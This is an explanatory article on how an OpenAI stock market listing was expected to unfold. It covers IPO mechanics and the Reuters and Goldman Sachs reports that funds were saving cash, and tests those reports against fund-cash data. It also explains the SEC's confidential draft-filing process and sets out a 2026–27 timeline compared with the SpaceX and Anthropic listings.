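# How investors prepared for an OpenAI stock market listing

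## What is an initial public offering, and where does OpenAI's stand?

As of early December 2026, OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is unlisted, meaning its shares do not trade on any stock exchange. It has begun the process of going public. On June 8 it announced that it had sent a confidential draft filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, which reviews the draft before the public can read it. The most specific date for the listing is the first half of 2027, which Kitson (2026) gives in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, an account of reporting by the *Financial Times*. Two days later, Forlini (2026) wrote only that the company plans to go public some time in 2027, in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

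An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Before an IPO, a company can sell new shares to selected investors at a negotiated price in private rounds. OpenAI has raised its share capital this way so far. Once a company is listed, anyone with a brokerage account can buy its shares, as can mutual funds that hold only traded shares. The company must also publish accounts on a fixed schedule, and its share price is updated every trading day.

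### The steps of an IPO

The company first hires investment banks as underwriters. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) names Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as OpenAI's. Underwriters usually buy the shares from the company slightly below the offer price and resell them to investors at the offer price, keeping the difference as their fee. They could be left with shares they can't sell, but this risk is small and brief because they sign the purchase agreement only after they have collected orders.

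The company and its banks, lawyers and auditors then write the S-1, the US registration form for an IPO. Its main part is the prospectus, which contains audited accounts, a list of risks, the intended use of the money and details of who owns and controls the company. SEC staff send questions, and the company revises the text until they have no more. The staff check whether the disclosure is complete, not whether the shares are worth buying, though people often mistake the regulator's sign-off for an endorsement of the shares.

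OpenAI is at this stage, and its prospectus will matter more than most. When it announced its filing, the company had never told the public how much money it was making or when it expected a profit, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The figures that have circulated since then are mostly leaks, and Forlini warns that such leaks often use non-standard measures.

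Once the prospectus is public, the executives spend a week or two pitching the company to fund managers in a series of meetings called a roadshow. By this point the prospectus includes a price range. The underwriters ask each investor how many shares it wants and at what price, and record the answers in an order book. The orders are not yet binding, and investors know that in a popular IPO they will receive only part of what they ask for, so many ask for more than they want. A book with orders for ten times the shares on offer is therefore weaker evidence of demand than it sounds.

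On the evening before trading starts, the company and its lead underwriters set the offer price. They tend to set it somewhat below the highest price at which they could have sold every share. The discount rewards investors for committing money to a company with no trading history, and it makes the share price less likely to fall on the first day. It also means the company raises less money, which founders have complained about for decades.

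The underwriters and the company then decide how many shares each investor gets, a step called allocation. The underwriters have wide discretion. Large institutions that seem likely to hold on to the shares usually receive most of them, and small investors get a minor portion through their brokers, if they get any. A fund that asked for 10 million shares might receive 1 million. It must pay within days, so it needs cash or assets it can sell quickly. In May 2026, the press reported that US funds were setting cash aside for this purpose.

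Trading opens the next day with an auction that matches buy and sell orders at a single opening price. That price can be far from the offer price. An investor without an allocation has to buy on the exchange and may pay much more than the funds paid the night before.

To help support the share price in the first weeks of trading, underwriters commonly sell about 15% more shares than the stated size of the offering, which leaves them owing shares they do not have. If the price drops below the offer price, they buy those shares on the exchange, which supports the price. If the price rises, they use an option to buy the shares from the company at the offer price, and the company raises more money from the offering.

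The final step comes months later, when the lockup ends. Insiders and early investors normally sign this contract with the underwriters, agreeing not to sell their shares for a set time after the IPO, often 180 days. No law requires a lockup, and the underwriters can release holders early. Some lockups end in stages. A lockup limits the float, which is the number of shares that outside investors can trade. When it ends, the float can grow several times over within a day, and the price may fall because many more holders can sell, or because buyers expected them to sell.

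### A trillion-dollar company that raises $50 billion

Press accounts of a large IPO tend to lead with the company's market value, which is the share price times all shares outstanding, whether or not anyone can trade them. The sum raised is much smaller. For example, a company with 950 million shares might issue 50 million new ones in its IPO at $1,000 each. It would then have 1 billion shares and a market value of $1 trillion, but it would have sold 5% of itself and raised $50 billion before the underwriters' fee. Its float would also be 5% until the lockup ends.

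The $1 trillion market value in this example comes from applying the $1,000 price paid for 5% of the shares to all of them. The holders of the other 95% could not all sell at $1,000, because trying to would drive the price down. With so few shares in the market, a modest amount of buying or selling can also move the value of the entire company. If the price rises 10% on the first day, market value goes up by $100 billion, twice the sum the IPO raised, but the company gets no more cash. The investors who received an allocation gain $5 billion, which the company would have raised itself if it had charged them $1,100 a share.

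The proceeds of an IPO go to whoever sells the shares. If the company issues new shares, it keeps the money, and the existing owners' stake shrinks, in the example from 100% to 95%. If existing holders such as early investors or employees sell their own shares, they keep the money. Many IPOs combine the two. If 20 million of the 50 million shares in the example came from early investors, buyers would still pay $50 billion and newspapers would still report a $50 billion IPO, but the company would receive only $30 billion. The company receives nothing from later trades on the exchange, but it can issue more shares whenever investors are willing to buy them. At a higher share price, it can raise the same amount by issuing fewer shares, which reduces the existing owners' stake by less.

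OpenAI's prospectus is not yet public, so this split is unknown. It matters because the company's main argument for listing is that it needs the money itself.

### Why OpenAI might want public money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to develop AI for the common good. In 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit still formally controls it. ChatGPT, its best-known product, launched in 2022. According to company figures cited by Kitson, ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying subscribers. Training and running the models behind it takes vast amounts of computing, and the company spends much more than it earns. Forlini cites a company projection, reported by *The Information*, that OpenAI's cash burn (the cash it spends beyond what it takes in) will reach $45 billion in 2026, more than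 it had previously expected.

A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover almost three years of spending at this year's rate. But that rate has been rising, and a company in this position has to arrange new funding long before its cash runs out.

OpenAI can borrow, sell more shares privately or sell shares to the public. Borrowing is hard to do cheaply because OpenAI has no official credit rating, according to Kitson. Private investors committed $122 billion in a round completed in March, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), but they have since become harder to persuade. At the end of September, Rao (2026), in *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*, cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking another $30 billion at a valuation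 of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since cut its aims to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and at the start of December it was still struggling to close the round. On those terms the new investors would get about 1.6% of the company, which is a small sale by the standards of an IPO.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, made the case for a stock market listing in an April interview carried by ABC News. She said public markets are "much bigger than the private markets if you believe compute is a competitive advantage". ("Compute" means computing power.) She also saw value in the scrutiny a listed company gets from the SEC and from outsiders who check its balance sheet, and called this a "credentializing moment". OpenAI was then valued at $852 billion, which Friar said would make it one of the 15 biggest companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies.

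Public funds do manage far more money than private technology investors, but public investors can read the same bad news. If the backers of the current round are right to balk at a $1.25 trillion valuation, a listing alone will not attract buyers at that price.

### How firm the 2027 date is

A confidential filing does not oblige a company to list. When OpenAI announced its own, it said that it had not decided on timing and that some things it wanted to do would likely be easier as a private company. The filing "gives us the option to go public sooner if that ends up being ...", OpenAI said in the statement, which ABC News printed.

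OpenAI's executives have since narrowed the range. Friar told employees on August 19 that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Less than a month later, the chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not list in 2026, citing safety work, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*. He added that the company would not rush, according to Estrada (2026) in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. On November 4, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in California that he expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. That is a weaker commitment than Friar's, since a company can be ready for an IPO without holding one.

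The newest reports, from December 4, mostly agree. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, describes a memo in which Brockman makes "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure, which counts a dollar that arrives soon as worth more than one that arrives later. Constantin, too, puts the listing in 2027. However, CFi.CN's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026), a short Chinese summary of remarks Friar made at an event in San Francisco, states that OpenAI has no listing plan for now. The summary does not attribute that statement to Friar, and the statement may mean only that OpenAI has set no date, so it is weak evidence against several reports and two executives.

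Named people have pointed to 2027, but the only sources for "the first half" are press reports. To meet that earlier date, OpenAI would still have to publish its prospectus, hold its roadshow and set a price by the end of June, which leaves little slack.

The main dates so far, all in 2026:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI completes a private round with $122 billion in commitments | EconoTimes |
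| June 8 | OpenAI announces its confidential filing | ABC News |
| August 19 | Friar tells staff that OpenAI will be public in 2027, if not sooner | PYMNTS |
| Mid-September | Altman rules out a listing in 2026 | Stan |
| November | Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, lists its shares | Forlini |
| December 2 | A press report puts OpenAI's listing in the first half of 2027 | Kitson |

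## What were US funds reported to be doing in May 2026?

On May 27, 2026, twelve days before OpenAI announced its filing, Anirban Sen of Reuters reported that large mutual funds and index funds were starting to set aside more cash and preparing to sell some of their shares in the largest listed companies. Sen wrote that they were doing this to make room for upcoming IPOs such as those of OpenAI and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

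A mutual fund pools many people's savings in one portfolio. Managers choose what an active fund holds, while an index fund holds the shares in a published index, in the same proportions. An active fund can decide to save up for an IPO, but an index fund has little reason to, so a report that both were doing it needs a close look.

Little of any cash that funds were setting aside in May can have been meant for OpenAI in particular, because SpaceX was much closer to listing. SpaceX was aiming for a market value of around $1.75 trillion, while OpenAI had not yet announced even a confidential filing. The only OpenAI figure Sen gave came from a Reuters report the previous October, which said the company might seek a valuation of $1 trillion or more.

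### The Goldman Sachs note

Sen's main source is a note that John Flood, a managing director in Goldman Sachs's trading business, sent to clients on May 22. Flood wrote that US equity mutual funds (those that invest in shares) had raised their cash balances before each of the four largest IPOs of the past few decades. This describes past IPOs, and for 2026 Sen gives no cash total, names no fund and quotes no fund manager.

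Flood was also more guarded about index funds, writing that they could be forced to sell some of their holdings when newly listed companies join an index. Sen opens the story with the stronger claim that index funds had already begun to set cash aside, but does not attribute it to anyone.

The online broker Tickmill names the four IPOs in *Institutional Insights*, its summary of Goldman research on the same question. They are Visa (2008), General Motors (2010), Facebook (now Meta, 2012) and Alibaba (2014). Each raised about 0.15% of the value of the S&P 500, which would be roughly $100 billion today. Mutual funds' cash rose by a median of 3% in the month before each IPO and fell by 2% afterwards. Tickmill does not break the figure down by IPO.

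The 3% is best read as growth in the amount of cash, not a rise of three percentage points in cash's share of assets. Mutual funds held 1.4% of their assets in cash when Goldman did the research, so a three-point rise would have more than tripled that share, and Tickmill calls the effect modest. Goldman put the funds' cash at about $181 billion. A 3% increase would add $5.4 billion, which would raise cash from 1.40% of assets to about 1.44% and pay for about a twentieth of a $100 billion IPO. Most of the money for the big IPOs of the past must therefore have come from somewhere else.

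Four cases are also very few. If cash were as likely to rise as to fall in any given month, it would rise before all four IPOs by chance one time in sixteen. Visa went public in March 2008, the same week that the investment bank Bear Stearns was forced to sell itself, so fund managers had plenty of other reasons to want cash. A proper test would compare the months before IPOs with ordinary months, and neither Sen nor Tickmill reports one.

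The Goldman research is hard to reconcile with the other half of the Reuters story, that funds were preparing to sell large-company shares. According to Tickmill, Goldman found no clear evidence that the four IPOs forced investors to sell the biggest companies. The S&P 500 fell about 1% in the month before and rose about 5% in the month after. Risky corporate bonds, which a share sale affects less directly, moved in much the same way, so Goldman attributed both movements to the wider economy.

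Goldman had a commercial interest in the listing and in funds' preparations for it. By June it was one of OpenAI's underwriters, and it earns fees when IPOs succeed. Trading desks also earn money when funds rearrange their portfolios. The bank has been publicly reassuring about the new listings. In Goldman Sachs' *Is the surge in US IPOs a warning sign for investors*, its chief US equity strategist, Ben Snider, treats the pickup as more of a return to normal than a boom. None of this makes the cash figures wrong, but an underwriter would welcome press reports that large funds are getting ready to buy.

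On the same day, a team at a rival bank, Bank of America, led by the strategist Michael Hartnett, told clients nearly the opposite: "No one cutting longs in stocks before historic IPOs," as quoted in Investing.com's *BofA's Hartnett sees sell signal for risk assets* (2026). (A long is a holding that gains when the price rises.) This conflicts with Sen's claim about the present, but Flood's sentence about past IPOs could still be true, since funds may have saved up for Visa's IPO and not for SpaceX's.

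### Why hold cash for an IPO, and what does it cost?

An active fund has only days to pay for the shares it is allocated in an IPO. If it already holds cash, it can pay without rushing to sell other investments. This is most useful when dozens of other funds have also been allocated shares and may all be selling shares in the same large companies at once to pay for them.

In 2021, mutual funds held less than 2% of their assets in cash, which Benny Adler, a trader at Goldman Sachs, believed was the lowest on record. He said that funds with so little cash have to sell something they own to buy something new, and he saw selling pressure on fast-growing sectors such as technology and health care. Funds were in a similar position in 2026, with 1.4% in cash.

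The cash reserve is mostly a convenience, though, because shares in large companies are among the easiest assets to sell. US share trades settle one business day later, so a fund that learns of its allocation in the evening can sell other shares the next morning and usually have the money in time.

Holding more cash can lower a fund's returns, because shares have returned more than cash over long periods. A $100 billion fund that raises its cash from 1.5% to 2% of assets frees $500 million. If shares return 4 percentage points a year more than cash, the fund gives up $20 million a year, or 0.02% of its assets, which few of its investors would notice.

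The benefit of raising the cash early is also small. The fund normally has to sell $500 million of shares whether it sells early or waits for its allocation, so selling early only lets it sell when the market is calmer. Suppose that selling in a rush would cost an extra 0.2%, or $1 million. At $20 million a year, holding the cash costs about $55,000 a day, so holding it for more than 18 days would cost more than selling in a rush. If the underwriters then grant the fund only a tenth of its order, it will have raised $450 million that it didn't need.

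On these assumptions, it makes sense to build up cash a few weeks before an IPO, when Goldman found the small historical increase, but not a year ahead. A fund that set aside $500 million in cash for OpenAI in May 2026 and kept it until June 2027 would give up around $22 million. It could reduce this amount by buying index futures, contracts that rise and fall with the market and tie up little cash. A manager who expects share prices to fall may want cash anyway, and the coming IPO would then be at most an extra reason to hold it.

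Investors judge index funds, however, by how closely they match their index, which contains no cash. An index fund with 0.5% of its assets in cash would lag its index by 0.1 percentage points in a year when shares beat cash by 20 points. That is a large gap for a fund that can charge as little as 0.03% a year.

An index fund also doesn't have to guess its allocation, because the index provider announces in advance which company will enter, when, and at what weight. The fund buys the new shares around the time of entry and pays for them by selling a small part of its other holdings. International Business Times' *How Hedge Funds Made Billions From Forced Buying of SpaceX Shares* (2026) put such purchases at $4.3 billion after SpaceX listed. According to Tickmill, Goldman estimated that if a $1 trillion company with a 10% float joined the S&P 500, funds tracking the index would have to sell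 shares in its existing members equal to less than 5% of a normal day's trading in them. Sen was therefore right that index funds would sell large-company shares, but they would do so when the new company entered the index and had no need to save up cash in May.

### Did funds' cash rise?

Public figures suggest that US equity funds did not build up much cash during the weeks when they were supposedly saving it. The best measure is the monthly liquidity ratio published by the Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade association, which shows liquid assets as a share of everything equity funds own. The ratio fell from 1.8% in March to 1.7% in April, according to the April issue of the institute's *Trends in Mutual Fund Investing* (2026). It was 1.6% in both May and June, the institute reported at the end of July.

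The cash ratio fell partly because rising share prices make cash a smaller part of a fund's total assets, even if the fund spends none of it. Equity funds' assets grew by 9.1% in April. Multiplying each month's ratio by that month's assets gives about $283 billion of cash in March, $292 billion in April, $285 billion in May and $284 billion in June. Rounding in the published ratio can shift each figure by up to $9 billion, so the amount of cash was roughly flat.

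Rounding could also hide a small rise in cash, such as the 3% rise Goldman found before past IPOs, which would add less than $9 billion. Cash that a fund raised and spent within June would not show up either. If equity funds as a whole had added half a percentage point, like the $100 billion fund in the example, they would have held nearly $90 billion more, but no rise close to that size occurred.

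Fund managers also had a more pressing need for cash, which was to pay investors who were withdrawing money. Investors took a net $110 billion out of equity mutual funds in May and another $105 billion in June, bringing the total for the first half of the year to $483 billion. May's withdrawals equaled more than a third of all the cash the funds held, so many funds had to sell shares whether or not they wanted to buy SpaceX. Investors had also withdrawn money in 2025, which the Investment Company Institute (2026) attributed in its annual factbook mainly to investors rebalancing their portfolios and moving to other kinds of product. Mutual funds that sold large-company shares in May could easily have been doing so to meet withdrawals.

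Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers has data from later in the year. It covers about 170 to 210 managers around the world, so it is a less precise guide to US mutual funds, but the managers report directly how much cash they hold. Sharecast News (2026) reported that their average cash level fell from 4.3% in April to 3.9% in May, the biggest monthly drop since February 2024. The bank conducted the May survey between May 8 and 14, just before Flood wrote his note.

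The average then rose to 4.1% in June. This is the best evidence for the Reuters story, but it is weak. *高处不胜寒？*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Hartnett thought managers were reducing risk before the summer. Managers had become more worried about AI shares, with 28% naming an AI bubble as the biggest risk to markets, up from 5% two months earlier. The managers in the June survey ran $465 billion in total, and 0.2% of that is less than $1 billion.

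By early July, after SpaceX had listed, managers' average cash level was down to 3.6%, according to 中财网's *美银紧急示警* (2026). The rise before the IPO and fall after it are consistent with managers saving up to buy SpaceX shares. However, cash fell by more than twice as much as it had risen, and managers had also become far more optimistic about the economy, with 41% expecting a boom, the highest share since 2022. That optimism would have led them to move cash into shares even without the SpaceX listing.

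Cash dipped again in August, to 3.5% (Jones, 2026, *Investors shrug off AI fears and turn bullish in August*), then went back up to 3.9% in September. By then a disorderly rise in US bond yields had replaced an AI bubble as managers' greatest fear (智通财经, 2026, *美银9月全球基金经理调查*), so they again had a reason for caution that had little to do with new listings.

November offers a clearer test of whether managers save up cash for giant IPOs, because Bank of America published its survey in the week Anthropic set its IPO price. If managers were saving up, cash should have risen, but HedgeCo's *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that it fell from 3.9% to 3.6%.

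Fund managers cut their technology holdings sharply in May 2026. The share of managers holding more technology than their benchmark, minus the share holding less, fell from 37% to 12%. John (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, that managers expected spending on AI data centres to slow and had moved towards bonds. Without that context, the selling could have been mistaken for preparation for Anthropic's IPO.

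| Survey (2026) | Average cash | Timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4.3% | Before the Reuters story | Sharecast News |
| May | 3.9% | Taken the week before Flood's note | Sharecast News |
| June | 4.1% | After the Reuters story | 卜 |
| July | 3.6% | After SpaceX listed | 中财网 |
| August | 3.5% | | Jones |
| September | 3.9% | | 智通财经 |
| October | 3.9% | | *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* |
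| November | 3.6% | Published in the week of Anthropic's IPO | *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* |

April's 4.3%, the highest figure in the table, was left over from managers' response to war in the Middle East. WealthBriefing reported that cash rose from 3.4% in February to 4.3% in March after the war broke out, the largest monthly increase since the start of the pandemic. That rise of 0.9 percentage points was more than four times the 0.2-point rise in June that might have been for SpaceX.

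## What does a confidential filing start, and what does it hide?

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, but it didn't say when it would list or how many shares it would sell. Funds need to know both to prepare. The SEC's review of the draft filing can take a few weeks or many months, and outsiders can't tell how far the review has got until the company publishes the document.

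### From the draft to the first trade

The company begins by uploading a draft S-1 to EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system. This is usually called a confidential filing, but it does not legally count as a filing. The company doesn't have to sign the draft, pay the registration fee or include its auditors' consent, according to SEC staff in *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024). It must promise in a cover letter to publish the document at least 15 days before its roadshow. The draft should be nearly complete, but under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) the company can leave out financial figures that it reasonably believes the published version won't need.

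SEC staff then check the draft for unclear passages and for accounts that seem to break the rules. Even a long review does not guarantee that the text is complete and accurate, according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), and the company remains responsible for any errors.

The staff send their questions in a comment letter. They might ask how the company counts its users, or when it books revenue from a multiyear contract. The first letter took about 30 days on average in March 2026, according to *Corp Fin’s Disclosure Review Program* (Dunshee, 2026), a lawyer's notes on a talk by SEC staff. It had taken about 70 days the previous November, when the staff returned from a record-long government shutdown to a backlog of more than 1,000 registration statements. The company answers each comment and usually sends an amended draft, which can prompt more questions.

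When the company is nearly ready to sell shares, it files the S-1 publicly, this time with signatures and signed audit reports. It must also publish its first draft and every amendment. If OpenAI goes ahead, anyone will be able to compare its June 2026 draft with the final text. The SEC staff's questions will stay private for longer, because the SEC releases its comment letters no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. By then the shares will have traded for about a month. In March 2026 the SEC was also about five months behind in releasing letters, according to Dunshee.

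The first public version of the filing often lacks the terms of the sale. SpaceX's omitted the number of shares, the price range and the amount to be raised, according to Stocktwits' *SpaceX IPO Takes Off*. Investors may learn these only when the roadshow begins, at least 15 days later. Anthropic (2026), for example, announced its share count and price range on the day its roadshow opened.

Once the SEC's staff have no more comments, the company asks the agency to declare the registration effective. Companies usually time the registration to take effect on the day they set the price. Until it does, nobody may sell the shares or accept an offer to buy them, so roadshow orders are not binding.

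### How confidential review began, and what changed in 2025 and 2026

US companies once had to file publicly from the start, as the law firm Goodwin recounts in *SEC Staff Expands Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025). Competitors could read a company's accounts months before its offering raised any money, and everyone could see if the company later abandoned the offering.

In 2012 Congress changed this for smaller companies through the JOBS Act, which was meant to encourage more of them to list. It let "emerging growth companies", now defined as those with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion, submit their drafts confidentially. Foreign companies already had a similar option, according to the law firm Fried Frank (2025). In July 2017 SEC staff opened confidential review to companies of any size, and OpenAI is relying on that change.

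OpenAI's draft has weaker legal protection than a small company's, because Congress guaranteed confidentiality by law only for small companies. OpenAI depends on an SEC staff policy, which the staff reserved the right to limit or end, and on an exemption for business secrets in the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records.

In March 2025 the staff widened the policy again, mostly for companies that had already listed. These companies can now submit a draft for a later share sale at any time after their IPO, rather than only within a year of it. The main change for a company like OpenAI is that its first draft no longer has to name its underwriters, according to the law firm Cooley (2025). The accounting firm Grant Thornton notes that IPOs kept the 15-day rule. In September 2026 the staff extended confidential review, with the same 15-day rule, to some issuers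 of asset-backed securities, which are bonds that pay out from pools of loans (Deloitte, *SEC Extends Draft Registration Statement Accommodations to Certain Issuers of Asset-Backed Securities*, 2026).

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed two packages of rules to make listing easier, which the law firm Manatt summarises in *SEC Proposes Significant Changes to Advance “Make IPOs Great Again” Agenda*. They would give newly listed companies of any size at least five years before the full disclosure requirements apply, according to Dunshee (2026). If the SEC adopts them in that form, a listed OpenAI might have to publish less in its first years than a company of its size would today.

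Congress has considered shortening the time the public gets to read the document. The House of Representatives passed the INVEST Act by 302 votes to 123 and sent it to the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Incentivizing New Ventures and Economic Strength Through Capital Formation (INVEST) Act*. The bill would write confidential review into law for all companies and require them to publish their drafts only 10 days before an IPO registration takes effect, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The current rule gives the public about three weeks, because companies must publish 15 days before the roadshow begins and the roadshow adds another week or so. Anthropic's S-1 was public for 23 days before pricing, while the INVEST Act would have required only 10.

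The U.S. Senate's *Encouraging Public Offerings Act of 2026* (2026), a rival bill from five senators of both parties, would also cover every company but keep the 15-day period, according to PolicyRisk's *Encouraging Public Offerings Act of 2026*.

### What OpenAI announced on June 8

OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) is two short paragraphs long. In the first, the company wrote that it had "recently" submitted the draft, without giving a date, and explained, "We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it." It also warned that it had not decided on timing. The second paragraph is legal wording.

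OpenAI had good reason to expect a leak, because on April 1 Bloomberg had reported SpaceX's confidential filing, citing unnamed people (Ludlow, 2026). By announcing its own filing, OpenAI could at least include the warning about timing. Anthropic had disclosed its filing a week before OpenAI did, in a more conventional notice. It said that the offering depended on market conditions and that it had not yet set the number of shares or the price.

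Both companies relied on Rule 135, an SEC rule for short notices of planned offerings. US law bans a company from offering shares before it files a registration statement, and the SEC can count publicity that builds interest in the shares as an offer. Submitting a confidential draft does not lift the ban, because the draft isn't a filing. Rule 135 lets a company announce a few basic facts before it files, such as the type of security and the expected timing, but not the names of its underwriters.

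That is why the names of OpenAI's banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, came from the press. Wheatley (2026) noted in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* that SpaceX had named the same two banks in its own filing. Anthropic later listed them as sources for its prospectus. Dina reported that OpenAI could list as soon as the autumn, but the company's own warning, though vaguer, proved more accurate.

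A company whose filing is under review can keep talking about its business. On the day of the announcement, Altman said in a separate statement that OpenAI aimed to build an automated AI researcher, speed up economic growth and give everyone a personal AI that surpasses people at many tasks, according to ABC News. Such statements worry securities lawyers if they start to sound like a sales pitch for the shares.

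Announcing the filing carried a small legal risk. SEC staff warn that a public statement about an offering may affect whether the SEC can refuse a Freedom of Information request for the draft filing.

OpenAI also planned to let employees sell shares at its valuation of the time, according to a CNN source whom Wheatley cites. A common reason for a company to list is that its employees hold valuable shares they can't sell, so a sale like this relieves some of the pressure to list.

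### Do large investors get a head start?

Another exception to the ban on early offers matters more to large funds. Rule 163B, which the SEC adopted in 2019, lets a company of any size privately ask institutions, before or after it files, whether they would buy its shares. Bankers call this testing the waters. The company can approach institutions that own at least $100 million of securities, and some smaller ones, mostly with more than $5 million in assets. It does not have to publish its slides, though SEC staff can ask to see them. It is still liable for misleading statements, and what it tells investors must not conflict with its registration statement.

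Companies don't have to disclose these meetings, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI has held any. A fund manager who attended one could question Friar months before the S-1 became public. Even a hint about timing would be useful. In the earlier example, a fund that held $500 million in cash for an IPO gave up about $55,000 a day, so learning that a listing would come in May rather than February would save it nearly $5 million.

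Large investors can also influence the price. After Anthropic held an investor day in October, some investors pushed for a valuation a quarter below one that had circulated earlier, according to FutureSearch's forecasting page *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?* Small investors had no comparable way to bargain.

Still, the head start is less useful than it looks. OpenAI has no listed shares, so nobody can trade on early impressions of it on an exchange, and every buyer can read the same prospectus before the sale. Share allocation gives a larger advantage, which abolishing confidential review would not change. Confidential review does give funds months to prepare their questions, while an individual has about three weeks to read several hundred pages.

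The main argument for confidentiality is that competitors also read prospectuses. When Anthropic published its S-1, OpenAI's managers could see that their closest rival had $112.4 billion in cash and similar assets on June 30, while Anthropic's managers have no such document from OpenAI. If OpenAI had been forced to publish in June 2026, it might have shown rivals its costs and margins a year before raising any money from the public.

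Confidentiality also makes it easier for a company to abandon an IPO. If it does so before filing publicly, its drafts and its letters to and from the SEC can stay private, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *U.S. SEC Expands Accommodations for Confidential Draft Registration Statements*. Customers and lenders then can't examine the abandoned prospectus. Without this option, some companies might never start the process.

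The office-rental company WeWork is the usual example of what can go wrong after publication. Private investors valued it at $47 billion in early 2019. It published its S-1 that August, fund managers balked at its losses and at its founder's dealings with the company, and it withdrew the offering within seven weeks. The fund managers had found problems that the private investors had missed or accepted, which is the best argument for giving buyers a reasonable time between publication and sale, though a company might see it as a reason to keep its draft private for as long as possible.

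### What the public still cannot read

The most important omission is the audited accounts. Under the rules in force when OpenAI submitted its draft, a company of its size normally had to provide three years of income and cash flow statements and two years of balance sheets. Friar told the Associated Press in April that OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for instance in how it measured revenue, according to ABC News. Outsiders cannot check that. An unnamed person gave the figure of $130 billion on OpenAI's balance sheet, whereas Anthropic can be sued if the cash figure in its S-1 is wrong.

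A confidential filing also hides the risk factors. Lawyers write this part of an S-1 defensively, so much of it would fit any company. The useful passages give specifics, such as how much revenue depends on a single customer or what happens if a data centre opens late.

The ownership table will show the stake of each director and top executive and of anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of voting shares. From this table and the description of the share classes, buyers can see how much voting power they will have. SpaceX, for example, disclosed in its S-1 that Musk would keep a majority of the votes through shares that carry 10 votes each, according to Stocktwits. Investors also got their first detailed look at the company's finances from that filing, 24 years after Musk founded it, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*.

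The S-1 must also describe related-party contracts, meaning deals above $120,000 in which a director, an executive, a large shareholder or one of their close relatives has a material interest. These matter at OpenAI because Microsoft has been both a major shareholder and a major supplier of its computing power. Investors would want to know whether OpenAI pays Microsoft a market price, but the published documents may not show this because companies can black out commercially sensitive terms in the contracts they attach.

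### When would OpenAI have to publish?

The other two companies' calendars are a fair guide to the timing. Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing becomes known | April 1 | June 1 | June 8 |
| Public filing | May 20 | October 26 | None by December 5 |
| Days in between | 49 | 147 | 180 so far |
| Roadshow begins | June 4 (plan) | November 10 | |
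| First trade | June 12 (plan) | November 19 | First half of 2027 (press reports) |
| Days from public filing to first trade | 23 (plan) | 24 | |

SpaceX's roadshow and trading dates come from press reports that Stocktwits cited before the listing. Wealth Professional gave June 8 as the start of the roadshow, so it may have begun a few days later than the table shows. SpaceX may also have submitted its draft some days before Bloomberg found out.

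Anthropic's confidential stage lasted three times as long as SpaceX's, but their public stages were almost equally long. Anthropic opened its roadshow on the first day the 15-day rule allowed, and Euronews' *Anthropic’s IPO price is due today. What should investors know?* (2026) gave November 18, eight days later, as the pricing date. FutureSearch had considered November 18 or 19 the earliest realistic pricing date. It found that the median time from public filing to pricing was 27.5 days across 22 large US IPOs since 2019, compared with 23 days for Anthropic.

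The reported window for OpenAI's first day of trading ends on June 30, 2027. To meet that date, OpenAI would have to publish its filing by June 6 if it then moved as fast as Anthropic did. June 6 is a Sunday, so the practical deadline is Friday, June 4, almost a year after OpenAI announced the confidential filing. At the median pace, it would have to publish around June 1. At the other end of the window, publishing on December 7, 2026, would allow a first trade on December 31, so even a January listing would require OpenAI to publish within weeks.

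The SEC is probably not holding OpenAI up. Its staff take 30 days to send a first letter, so they have had time for several rounds of comments since June. But the company must keep its draft up to date, and the staff may have questions about new figures.

The age of the accounts also affects the choice of date, because SEC rules limit how old a company's latest figures can be when its registration takes effect. Anthropic's June figures expired on November 12, two days after its roadshow began, so it needed third-quarter figures before it could set a price. For a company that has not yet listed, September figures normally expire in mid-February, and it then needs audited accounts for the whole year. From about mid-May, it must also add first-quarter figures.

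OpenAI could therefore list using its September figures if it published its filing by about January 20. If it missed that date, it would have to wait for the audit of its 2026 accounts. Large companies often finish their audits in February, which would allow OpenAI to publish in late February or March and start trading in late March or later. The later dates look more likely, because OpenAI was still trying to close its private round at the start of December.

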